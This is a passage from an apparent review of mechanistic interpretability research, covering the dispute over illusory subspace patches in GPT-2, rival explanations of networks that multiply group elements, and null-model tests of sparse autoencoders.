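| What the researchers patched | Score difference removed | Preferences flipped |
|---|---|---|
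| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right answer, yet patching one direction inside the same MLP removed almost half of the score difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output (the disconnected part). The effect of patching the direction in the residual stream barely depended on its disconnected part. The researchers had also separately calculated a direction based on what the later attention heads respond to. Its cosine similarity with the residual stream direction was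 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

As a null model, they also gave an imitation MLP random weights, trained a DAS direction on its hidden values, and added the change that patching caused in its output to the real layer's output. This removed even more of the score difference than patching the direction in the trained MLP. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the patch must have worked because of the layer's position between the two groups of heads. This is probably the most convincing evidence in the paper because it does not depend on the definition of an illusion.

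Makelov and colleagues admitted that the true explanation of a model's behavior is hard to identify. One could also describe the MLP as containing two signals about name order that normally cancel out. They thought this less likely, partly because the same argument would apply to almost every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the computation. They recommended running DAS on the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the patch, and checking the result against evidence beyond the model's output.

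### The link to weight edits

The team found the same pattern with facts. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and trained a separate DAS direction for each pair. Patching an MLP along that direction often made the model output the other fact's answer. Patching the whole MLP did not, and neither did patching along the direction with its disconnected part removed.

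The ICLR version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proves that every such patch has a matching rank-one edit, the kind of weight change that ROME makes. Let u be the MLP's hidden values for the Eiffel Tower, u′ its values for the Colosseum, and W the matrix that turns hidden values into the layer's output. A patch along v changes the output by

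((u′ − u) · v) Wv.

A rank-one edit replaces W with W + abᵀ, which changes the output for u by (b · u) a. The two changes are equal if

a = ((u′ − u) · v) Wv and b · u = 1.

Many choices of b meet the second condition. The one that disturbs other inputs least has the same form as in ROME, with u as the key.

In the small network, when x = 1 and x′ = 5, a is 4, and b = (1, 0, 0) meets the condition. The edit changes the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1), which connects the disconnected value to the output. An input of 1 now produces 5, as it did with the patch. But an input of 2 produces 10, because an edit is permanent and a patch affects only one run. In GPT-2 XL, where different subjects produce different keys, the researchers found that patches and their matching edits changed the model's answers to almost the same extent.

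The proof covers only the conversion of patches into edits. In the longer preprint, Makelov and colleagues also tried the reverse and found that an ordinary patch could not reproduce a ROME edit, because v must have length one. A less constrained intervention along one direction came close in layers 20 to 35. Removing its disconnected part cut the rewrite score, the measure that the critics of fact editing had used, to below 0.001. This may explain why the critics found that edits work in layers where tracing finds little, since an edit can create a route through a layer that never stored the fact.

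### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the label "illusion". They take the test as a definition, under which a direction is illusory if its patch loses most of its effect when researchers remove the disconnected part. They argue that this definition would also label good explanations illusory. Ordinary inputs change both the values that later computation uses and those it ignores, so a direction that follows the natural variation in the data will usually have a disconnected part. They agree that the effect is common in MLPs, but see it as a fact about how networks represent information, which interpretability methods should be able to discover.

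They also point out that the same network can have more than one correct description. If one rotates the first two hidden values of the small network by 45 degrees, they become two copies of the input with opposite effects, and the network computes

x − x + x.

The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 replaces the first copy with x′, which gives x′ − x + x = x′. In this description nothing is dormant, and the patch changes a value that already represented the input.

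They also object to the experiments. They consider the 4.2% flip rate a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 performs the task correctly more than 90% of the time and DAS flipped about 85% of answers in their own work on a larger model. They think the score difference can mislead, too. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the patch removes about half of the score difference without really changing the model's behavior.

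The critics object most strongly to the experiment on facts, because the team trained each direction on a single pair and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may represent only an instruction to return the other answer. The critics would train on many examples and test on new ones, as in any other use of machine learning.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got nearly the same results, with a flip rate of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two sides therefore agree that the MLP carries little of the information about name order that the model uses. They disagree about whether DAS produced a false finding or no finding.

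### Testing the arguments on the small network

The reply's main counterexample is the direction (0, 0, 1), which selects only the third value and is obviously the right one. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). For x = 1 and x′ = 5, a patch with this remainder raises the output only to 1.8, 20% of the way to 5, so the right direction seems to fail the test.

But the remainder has length less than one, and the patching formula uses the direction twice, once to measure the difference between the runs and once to write it in, so a short vector weakens the patch twice. Rescaling the remainder to length one removes the loss completely. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code does this, but they write that it would make the supposed illusion even larger.

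| Direction | Full patch | Remainder, not rescaled | Remainder, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the third value alone | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the dormant pathway | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, the natural variation in the data | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The percentages show how far each patch moves the output from x to x′. Without rescaling, the dormant pathway scores best on the test and the direction that exactly reproduces an ordinary run on x′ scores worst, which would be a serious flaw. With rescaling, a good direction no longer fails just because the data also vary in ways that don't affect the output. If the two runs differ only along v, removing the disconnected part and rescaling doesn't change the effect of the patch.

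If one treats all three values as a single component, the rescaled test still gives no reason to reject the dormant pathway, so the small network does not support the original paper either. The test works if the first two values stand for the MLP and the third for the residual stream that bypasses it. Patching both MLP values, or only the connected part, (0, 1), then leaves the output unchanged, while patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes it to x′. GPT-2 showed the same pattern, although its middle layer was not completely dormant.

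So whether a patch is illusory depends on where one draws the boundaries between components. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged this in a footnote, calling the distinctions in the small network artificial. They had also answered the argument from rotation by pointing out that, in a real model, the rotation that makes the dormant pathway look natural would have to mix values from an MLP with values from outside it, and there is considerable evidence that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on findings from other models and tasks rather than on algebra.

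The objection about training does not apply to the small network, where the patch works for every pair of inputs. Any direction (v₁, v₂, v₃) of length one with

(v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃) = 1

changes the output from x to exactly x′. All three directions in the table meet this condition, so more training pairs would not help DAS choose between them. The name experiment also followed most of the reply's advice, since it used several hundred training pairs and tested on new sentences. The objection is much stronger against the experiment on facts, which says little about what DAS finds when researchers use it as intended. That experiment still shows that a successful patch is poor evidence that a layer stores a fact.

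The objection about score differences is correct in principle but does not fit this case well. The model's average score difference was about 3.5, so it gave "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John". Removing 46.7% of that difference reduces the ratio to between 6 and 7, which is a real drop in the model's confidence but usually doesn't change its answer. The circuit spreads the position signal over several heads, so patching any one of them would probably not flip many answers either.

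### From forum post to proceedings

The argument first appeared in a 2023 LessWrong post, which already included the random-weight test. The NeurIPS 2023 website also lists *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, probably because of a workshop, since ICLR published the paper the following year. The long preprint came out in November 2023 and the reply on January 23, 2024, before ICLR met in Vienna that May.

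The ICLR paper includes thanks to its anonymous reviewers and an appendix section for figures added during revision. These appear to include a diagram of the circuit and a step-by-step drawing of the patch, which suggests that the reviewers found the geometry hard to follow. The figures could have been added without a reviewer's request, but such additions are common after review.

The ICLR version contains two errors. In the caption of the main results table, a higher score means a less successful patch and 100% means no change. In the text and the preprint's caption, a higher score means a more successful patch and zero means no change. A reader who relied on the published caption would conclude that the patch of the whole residual stream had failed. An appendix also describes the third hidden value as disconnected, when the disconnected value is the first. Neither error affects the results,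 and the authors may have introduced both after the reviewers had finished.

The proceedings confirm that Geiger is the third of four authors on the paper by Makelov and colleagues. The November preprint lists only the other three, who thank Geiger for help with writing parts of the paper and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". Geiger is therefore named as an author on both the conference paper and a reply to the longer version of it. Neither version explains the difference in authorship. The ICLR abstract is somewhat more cautious than the preprint's, since it attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to patching subspaces, but it keeps the word "illusions" and the main results.

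The ICLR paper does not cite the reply, so someone who finds it in the proceedings will not learn that one of its authors had publicly disputed the argument. The reply seems never to have gone through formal peer review, and its pages are headed "Preprint". Makelov, Lange and Nanda commented on a draft, so the people best placed to object had a chance to do so, much as Distill's editors had recommended. The mistaken footnote about rescaling still remained in the reply. A conference reviewer could have found the mistake with a few lines of arithmetic, but only if they had thought to check the footnote.

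Later researchers do not seem to have settled the dispute. Geiger and Nanda worked together again after it, for example on the list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. Others have since tried to divide a model's internal values into subspaces without choosing a variable first, to avoid guessing the mechanism in advance. Their objection to methods like DAS is different from the one Makelov and colleagues raised.

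## Three papers on how a small network multiplies group elements

The disputes over GPT-2 were hard to settle partly because nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 produces its answers. Researchers also disagreed about a much simpler network, with one layer of hidden neurons, that multiplies group elements, a task mathematicians understand completely. ICML accepted one explanation in 2023 and a contradictory one in 2024. A third team then showed how the two fit together and tested how much of the network's accuracy an explanation could guarantee.

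### Groups and the task

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to get another element of the set. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. When you combine three or more elements, where you put the brackets doesn't affect the result. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 9 + 5 = 2, adding 12 changes nothing, and adding 7 undoes adding 5.

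The ways of reordering a row of objects also form a group. Combining two reorderings means doing one and then the other, and here the order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in reverse order gives CAB. Five objects have 120 reorderings, which form the group called S₅.

The network receives two elements of a group and has to output their product. It gets each element only as an arbitrary label, so it must learn the group's structure from examples. S₅, the group of permutations of five objects, has 14,400 possible ordered pairs of elements. Training produces grokking, the same late jump in accuracy on new examples that Nanda and colleagues had studied in modular addition, or clock arithmetic.

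For inputs x and y, the score of a possible answer z is

bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron i has a number lᵢ for the left input and a number rᵢ for the right one. It adds them, applies ReLU, and uses its output weights uᵢ to raise or lower the score of each answer. A full explanation has to describe these numbers and show why the right answer gets the highest score.

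### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the earlier explanation of clock addition to any finite group. They used representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

Every finite group has a short list of basic, or irreducible, representations that make up all the others. One of those for S₅, the "sign" representation, assigns +1 to a reordering made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. Another, the "standard" representation, assigns each reordering a 4 × 4 matrix.

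In the matrix account, the network works as follows:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Its hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

The product of the three matrices is ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest for the identity, and abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab, so the right answer gets the top score. With the sign representation, many wrong answers also get the top score, so a network that uses it needs another representation as well.

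On a clock with n hours, ρ(k) is the matrix that rotates a flat plane by the angle 2πk/n:

ρ(k) = [cos(2πk/n), −sin(2πk/n); sin(2πk/n), cos(2πk/n)],

with the semicolon separating the two rows. The trace is twice the cosine, and combining a, b and the inverse of c gives a + b − c, so the score is

2 cos(2π(a + b − c)/n).

Learning several representations helps a network separate the right answer from the wrong ones. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, one representation gives the right answer, 2, a score of 2 cos(2π) = 2. The opposite hour, 8, scores −2, but the neighboring hours, 1 and 3, score 1.73, nearly as high as the right answer. A second representation that rotates five times as far for each hour also gives the right answer a score of 2, but it gives the neighbors −1.73. When the network adds the two scores, the right answer gets 4, its neighbors get 0, and no wrong answer gets more than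 2.

Chughtai and colleagues examined one network trained on S₅ in detail. The traces of the sign and standard representations alone explained 84.8% of the variation in its 120 output scores, which could have varied in 120 independent ways. Discarding the remaining variation reduced the network's loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) by 70%. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, seven used only the sign representation, and two never became active.

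The researchers also found a component of the hidden activity that varied with ρ(ab), and recovered the standard matrices from it almost exactly. Removing this component raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the components that depended on a or b alone made no difference. They found similar patterns in networks trained on seven different groups, although the learned representations varied between training runs.

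### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up for reorderings of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. For example, 24 of the 120 reorderings of five objects leave the object in place 5 where it is, and these 24 form a subgroup of S₅. Grouping all 120 reorderings by where that object ends up gives five blocks of 24, called cosets of the subgroup.

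Consider a neuron that detects whether the product moves an object from place 5 to place 1. The first reordering moves the object in place 5 to some place in between. The second brings an object to place 1 from some place. The product moves the object from 5 to 1 only if these two places are the same. The neuron can check this by addition, using numbers like these from an example in the paper:

| Place in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
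|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first reordering moves the object from place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if the second reordering moves the object from this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers cancel if the first reordering moves the object in place 5 to the same place from which the second fills place 1. If the first instead moves it to place 4 and the second fills place 1 from place 2, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron is then active, which rules out every answer that moves an object from place 5 to place 1. An output of zero is ambiguous because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, but another neuron with the opposite signs can detect those cases. Neurons for all 25 pairs of places are enough to identify any reordering of five objects.

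Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups (156 in S₅) for the one whose cosets best explained the neuron's input values. For more than 99.2% of neurons, these values varied less within cosets than overall, and for most of those neurons the variation within cosets was almost zero. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

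They then changed the networks to test the coset account. If it is right, reversing the signs of both inputs' numbers should be harmless, because matching numbers still cancel, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing only one input's signs reduced accuracy to zero. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that a neuron would output zero only when its two numbers canceled. The networks had never trained with this function, but accuracy was perfect and the loss fell.

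### Where the accounts conflict

Both teams found that the network's activity concentrated on a few representations, that its scores followed the traces, and that the neurons involved were necessary. They also agreed about the sign representation, where multiplying matrices only means multiplying +1 and −1.

The researchers disagreed about whether the network stores larger matrices and multiplies them. Apart from the sign representation, Stander and colleagues found no evidence that it stores or multiplies matrices. They thought the scores followed the traces because the network counts how many cosets the product and a possible answer share.

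The standard representation of S₅ shows why the scores alone cannot settle this. For that representation,

trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) = (number of objects that ab and c move to the same place) − 1.

The right answer puts all five objects in the same positions as the product does, so its trace is 4. An answer that differs by one swap matches the product on three objects, so its trace is 2. A network that multiplied matrices could therefore give each answer the same score as a network that counted matching objects.

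The recovered matrices also do not show that the network obtained ρ(ab) by multiplying. Chughtai and colleagues recovered them from a component they had chosen because it varied with ρ(ab), so the matrices show only that the information was present. Researchers in natural language processing had encountered a similar problem with probes.

Stander and colleagues also had positive evidence against the matrix account, which does not predict that neurons will be constant on cosets or that the absolute value will improve the network. Neurons that tracked the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%, while the correlation between neurons for different but closely related subgroups was about zero. The matrix account does not explain this difference, since neurons for closely related subgroups often share a representation.

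### How the accounts fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the earlier accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. (Wilson Wu, the lead author, is not the Wu who replied to the paper on patching subspaces.) They found that the representation matrices in these networks rearrange the vectors within a small, fixed set, which they call a ρ-set. For reorderings of four objects, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each reordering turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. For five objects, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

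A neuron's number for an input g has the form

aᵀρ(g)b,

where b is a vector from the ρ-set and a is a fixed direction. The number comes from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also depends only on which vector b turns into. All the elements that turn b into the same vector form a coset, so the number is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's numbers have this form exactly when they have both of the properties that the earlier papers found.

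Their description also covers what each paper had left out. The matrix account lacked an explanation of how a layer of ReLUs multiplies matrices. The coset account omitted which numbers the network assigns to the cosets and how its output weights turn 25 separate tests into an answer.

In Wu and colleagues' formula for the five-vector set, each possible answer implies five statements about where objects go, and each statement has its own neuron. The neuron computes a sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The formula subtracts the five outputs from the answer's score. The right answer implies only true statements, so all five sums are zero and nothing is subtracted. For a wrong answer, some sums are not zero, but the five add up to zero, so at least one must be positive and lower the score. If the wrong answer differs by one swap, for example, the sums might be 2, −2, 0,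 0 and 0, and its score drops by 2. The right answer therefore scores highest even without the extra neurons that cover negative sums.

In this description, the network never needs to multiply two matrices, so Stander and colleagues were right on the main point in dispute. But the explanation still requires representations. A function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations, so cosets alone do not explain why each neuron uses only one.

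### From an explanation to a proven accuracy

Wu and colleagues wanted to test explanations without relying on anyone's judgment of which sounded better. They adapted a method that their coauthor Jason Gross had presented with other colleagues at the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove it is accurate without trying every input.

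The proof has four steps:

1. A program uses the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. The program calculates the margin by which the idealized network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

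If the idealized network's margin is 10 and the difference between the networks can reduce it by at most 7, the real network's margin for the right answer is at least 3. The share of pairs that pass this test is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy. A false explanation cannot push the bound above the true accuracy, because the idealized network would then differ too much from the real one.

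The explanation based on ρ-sets also makes checking a network faster, because the margin in the idealized network is the same for every pair of inputs and the program needs to check only one. The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The gap widens for larger groups, since the time to try every input grows with the cube of the group's size, while the proof's time grows with the square.

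The team trained 100 networks on S₅.

| Basis of the guarantee | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% |
| Coset explanation | 0% |
| ρ-set explanation, all networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-set explanation, without networks that visibly departed from it | 91.7% |

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 networks and close to zero for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not follow the explanation. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and in others, neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. The 91.7% figure covers the 55 networks without either problem, so it describes how well the explanation works where it applies.

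The bound of zero for the coset explanation is not strong evidence against it. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they assumed the worst where it left something open. They accept that some of these assumptions may have been too harsh and that a poor bound doesn't count strongly against an explanation. A high bound is much more informative, because it shows that the explanation accounts for the network's accuracy, which neither earlier paper had shown so directly.

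### What reviewers could have noticed

Both ICML papers came out before the conference made reviews public, so the best evidence of what the reviewers could have noticed is in the papers themselves.

Reviewers of *A Toy Model of Universality* had no rival explanation to compare it with, but they could still have asked how the hidden layer multiplies 4 × 4 matrices, since Chughtai and colleagues worked this out only for the one-dimensional case. In the neurons that used the standard representation, only 11.3% of the variation corresponded to ρ(ab). Another 12.1% was unexplained, and Chughtai and colleagues suggested it was a side effect of multiplying with a single ReLU.

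The paper also found that the networks learned the standard representation of S₅ more often than a second representation with 4 × 4 matrices over 50 training runs. This was unexpected because the second should perform better for weights of a given size. Wu and colleagues later found a likely reason. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the second has ten and needs 100, most of a 128-neuron layer.

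A reviewer who pressed either point would probably not have discovered cosets, which Stander and colleagues noticed only after plotting a single neuron's input numbers and seeing that they took just a few distinct values. But a reviewer could reasonably have asked the authors to present the multiplication step as a hypothesis. The paper under review instead says that the algorithm can "completely characterize" what networks learn on this task.

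The reviewers of the coset paper almost certainly noticed the conflict, because the abstract mentions it and a whole section compares the two accounts. They could have asked for a null model. Wu and colleagues later repeated the interventions on a network they knew could not fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions would have exposed a badly wrong explanation, but passing them only weakly supported the coset account. The reviewers also let through, or never saw, an inconsistency about the absolute-value test. The text puts the new loss at about half the original, but in the results table it fell by a factor of about five million.

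### Failed review or normal correction

In consecutive years, the same conference accepted two papers that each claimed a complete explanation of the same network, and the explanations were incompatible. This can easily be presented as a failure of peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens its argument for a new reviewing system with this example.

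The history fits normal scientific correction better. Chughtai and colleagues released their code, and Stander and colleagues could recreate the experiment exactly. Chughtai discussed the project with them, and Nanda told them not to "hold back for fear of offending" him. ICML then accepted their paper, which disputed one from the year before, so in this case it did not reject critical work for lack of novelty. The third preprint appeared in October 2024, 20 months after the first. Each team kept most of its predecessors' observations and corrected the explanation, and nobody could have expected a reviewer to do that work in a few weeks.

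Reviewers should not have let either paper claim completeness. They could easily have asked for narrower claims, and readers would then have known which steps were still guesses.

The case is also a poor guide to how quickly errors in other interpretability papers are found. These researchers could test every possible input, draw on a century of mathematics, and train another hundred networks with little compute. Stander and colleagues pointed out that people who study real language models have none of these advantages. Even with these advantages, Wu and colleagues understood only about half of the networks they trained, by their own count.

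Later researchers have built on all three papers but describe the outcome differently. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues wrote in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the coset paper refuted the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. But exact cosets cannot explain addition on a clock with a prime number of hours, such as the 113-hour clock in the grokking paper, because the group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that a neuron responds to similarly rather than identically.

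*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron toward a single irreducible representation, and that the matrix describing how the neuron uses that representation has the simplest possible structure (rank one). Numbers of the form aᵀρ(g)b also have this structure. The proof applies to networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU and that train on every pair, so it does not cover the networks in the dispute.

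*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the representation algorithm as proven correct and its use by trained networks as an empirical finding. Stander and colleagues had already disputed that finding in 2023, though not the proof, and a year later Wu and colleagues proposed a different mechanism in place of the multiplication step.

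## Sparse autoencoders: early acceptance and later tests

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) dominated the field in 2024 and early 2025, and papers about them were harder to review than the group-multiplication papers. An SAE turns a model's internal values into features that often have readable descriptions, but nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so reviewers could not check the features against one.

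### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's team found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition is the cause, the model's features are directions in its activation space that don't correspond to single neurons, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find them.

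The SAE takes a list x of internal values and calculates how active each feature in its dictionary is:

c = ReLU(Mx + b),

where M and b are numbers it learns. It then rebuilds the list by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activity:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ.

Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero, and α sets the balance between the two.

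Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct x perfectly by giving the first two features activities of 3 and 4, or by giving the third an activity of 5. Good reconstruction therefore can't show that the features are the right ones. The penalty is 7α in the first case and 5α in the second, so training favors using the third feature alone. Choosing features this way assumes that the model uses only a few at a time.

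The penalty also distorts the result slightly. If α is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the third feature has an activity of 4.95, not 5. Many later variants enforce sparsity in other ways. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a version called TopK, which keeps the k largest activities, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

### Two routes to publication in 2023

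Two teams announced similar results within three weeks of each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small public Pythia models. They posted the preprint on September 15 and last revised it on October 4, the day Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) on its own website without formal review.

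Cunningham and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe each feature from examples of text that activated it. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The researchers printed scores for the first five features in one dictionary instead of choosing the best, and these ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

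On average, SAE features scored higher than the model's individual dimensions, random directions, and the directions that two standard statistical methods found. This advantage shrank in later layers. One of the statistical methods, independent component analysis, did about as well as the SAE in layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer. One member of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. When they replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides.

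They also ran a null model, shuffling the numbers in each of the transformer's weight matrices and training an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "span", and the team couldn't make much sense of the others. They concluded that the features of the trained model reflected more than the distribution of words in the data.

ICLR accepted the preprint by Cunningham and colleagues as a poster in 2024, with Robert Huben now listed as first author. The team had already presented it at a NeurIPS workshop. The paper had the better comparison with other methods, but its main experiments did not include a network with random weights. Testing random directions in a trained model shows whether the SAE finds better directions than chance, but not whether the SAE's directions would also look meaningful in an untrained model. Each team would have benefited from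 a reviewer who asked for the other team's control.

Stephen Casper thought the lack of review did matter. In May 2024 an Anthropic article reported SAE results on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper objected that the article made sweeping claims, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and omitted earlier work on interpretability illusions. Casper wrote that peer review normally reduces such problems. This is plausible for the wording, since ICLR had required the "Mary" and "John" paper to tone down its claims. It is less convincing for the experiments, because the unreviewed 2023 article included the null model and the reviewed paper's main experiments did not.

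### Random networks and readable features

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the random-weights test on many layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized the models in several ways, including drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones and using the weights from before training. As a stricter control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each input token with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

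They trained a TopK SAE on each layer they studied and sampled 100 features from it. One language model wrote a description of each feature, then tried to distinguish correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomized versions was larger in the smallest models, which may partly explain why Anthropic's one-layer transformer had passed the test in 2023.

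The preprint first appeared in January 2025 as "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". Some readers compared it to a brain-imaging study that seemed to detect activity in a dead salmon. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, defenders of SAEs accepted the results but blamed the scoring method. A random network still carries information about the current input word, so an SAE can find features that respond to one word. These features are the easiest to describe and predict, so they score highly even though the network has learned nothing. One commenter noticed that all three sample features from random networks in the paper's appendix were single-word features.

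The version that ICLR 2026 accepted includes a measurement that supports this reply. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "span" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy increased in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random networks it was generally lower and did not show this increase.

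In the ICLR title, the fault also lies with the metrics, whereas in the original title it lay with SAEs. The authors explicitly deny that SAEs learn nothing useful from trained models. Faulting the metrics is the more defensible conclusion. The public record of titles does not show whether reviewers or the forum critics prompted the change.

### Null models in 2026

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They first used artificial data built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, represented in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost exclusively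 the most common features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them.

They then trained three restricted versions of SAEs on Gemma and Llama models. The first fixed the features' directions at random values. The second fixed the weights that determine when each feature becomes active, also at random values. The third let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

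The third version almost matched ordinary SAEs. It scored 0.88 for readable features, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE, and in one comparison it explained 79% of the variation, compared with 85%. It did as well or better on a test of editing facts, such as changing the country Paris is in without changing the language spoken there. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which is in ICML's 2026 program, concludes from such results that passing the usual tests doesn't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

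This is a weaker null model than it sounds. The Gemma model has 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If r is a feature's random starting direction and f is a meaningful direction perpendicular to it, the SAE may use

0.8r + 0.6f.

This direction satisfies the restriction but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, so the SAE can learn quite a lot about f while staying "near" a random direction.

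The two stricter versions did worse. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variation and scored roughly 0.6 on the editing test, compared with a little over 0.7 for the trained SAE. Each version still learned something, because the other half of the SAE was free to train. But on one probing test, fixed random directions matched the trained SAE at 0.70, which is good evidence that we can learn little about the directions from a high score on that test. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a judgment on SAEs.

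*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) looked for a test that random networks would fail. It also found high readability scores for an SAE trained on a random GPT-2, but when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start, the features did not reappear. They propose checking whether features are stable across training runs as well as whether people can read them. Stability would rule out some accidents of training, but it would not by itself show that the model uses a feature.

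Researchers have also applied the random-weights control to other methods. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way to find features in a model's raw dimensions without training an SAE. The paper repeats the search on three models with random weights. None of 175 features passed its threshold in two of the models, and 11 did in the third. A method can therefore do well on trained models and find few features in random ones, as it should.

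### Comparisons with simpler tools

A readable feature may still be no use for anything. Researchers tested this by giving SAEs jobs that simpler methods could also do.

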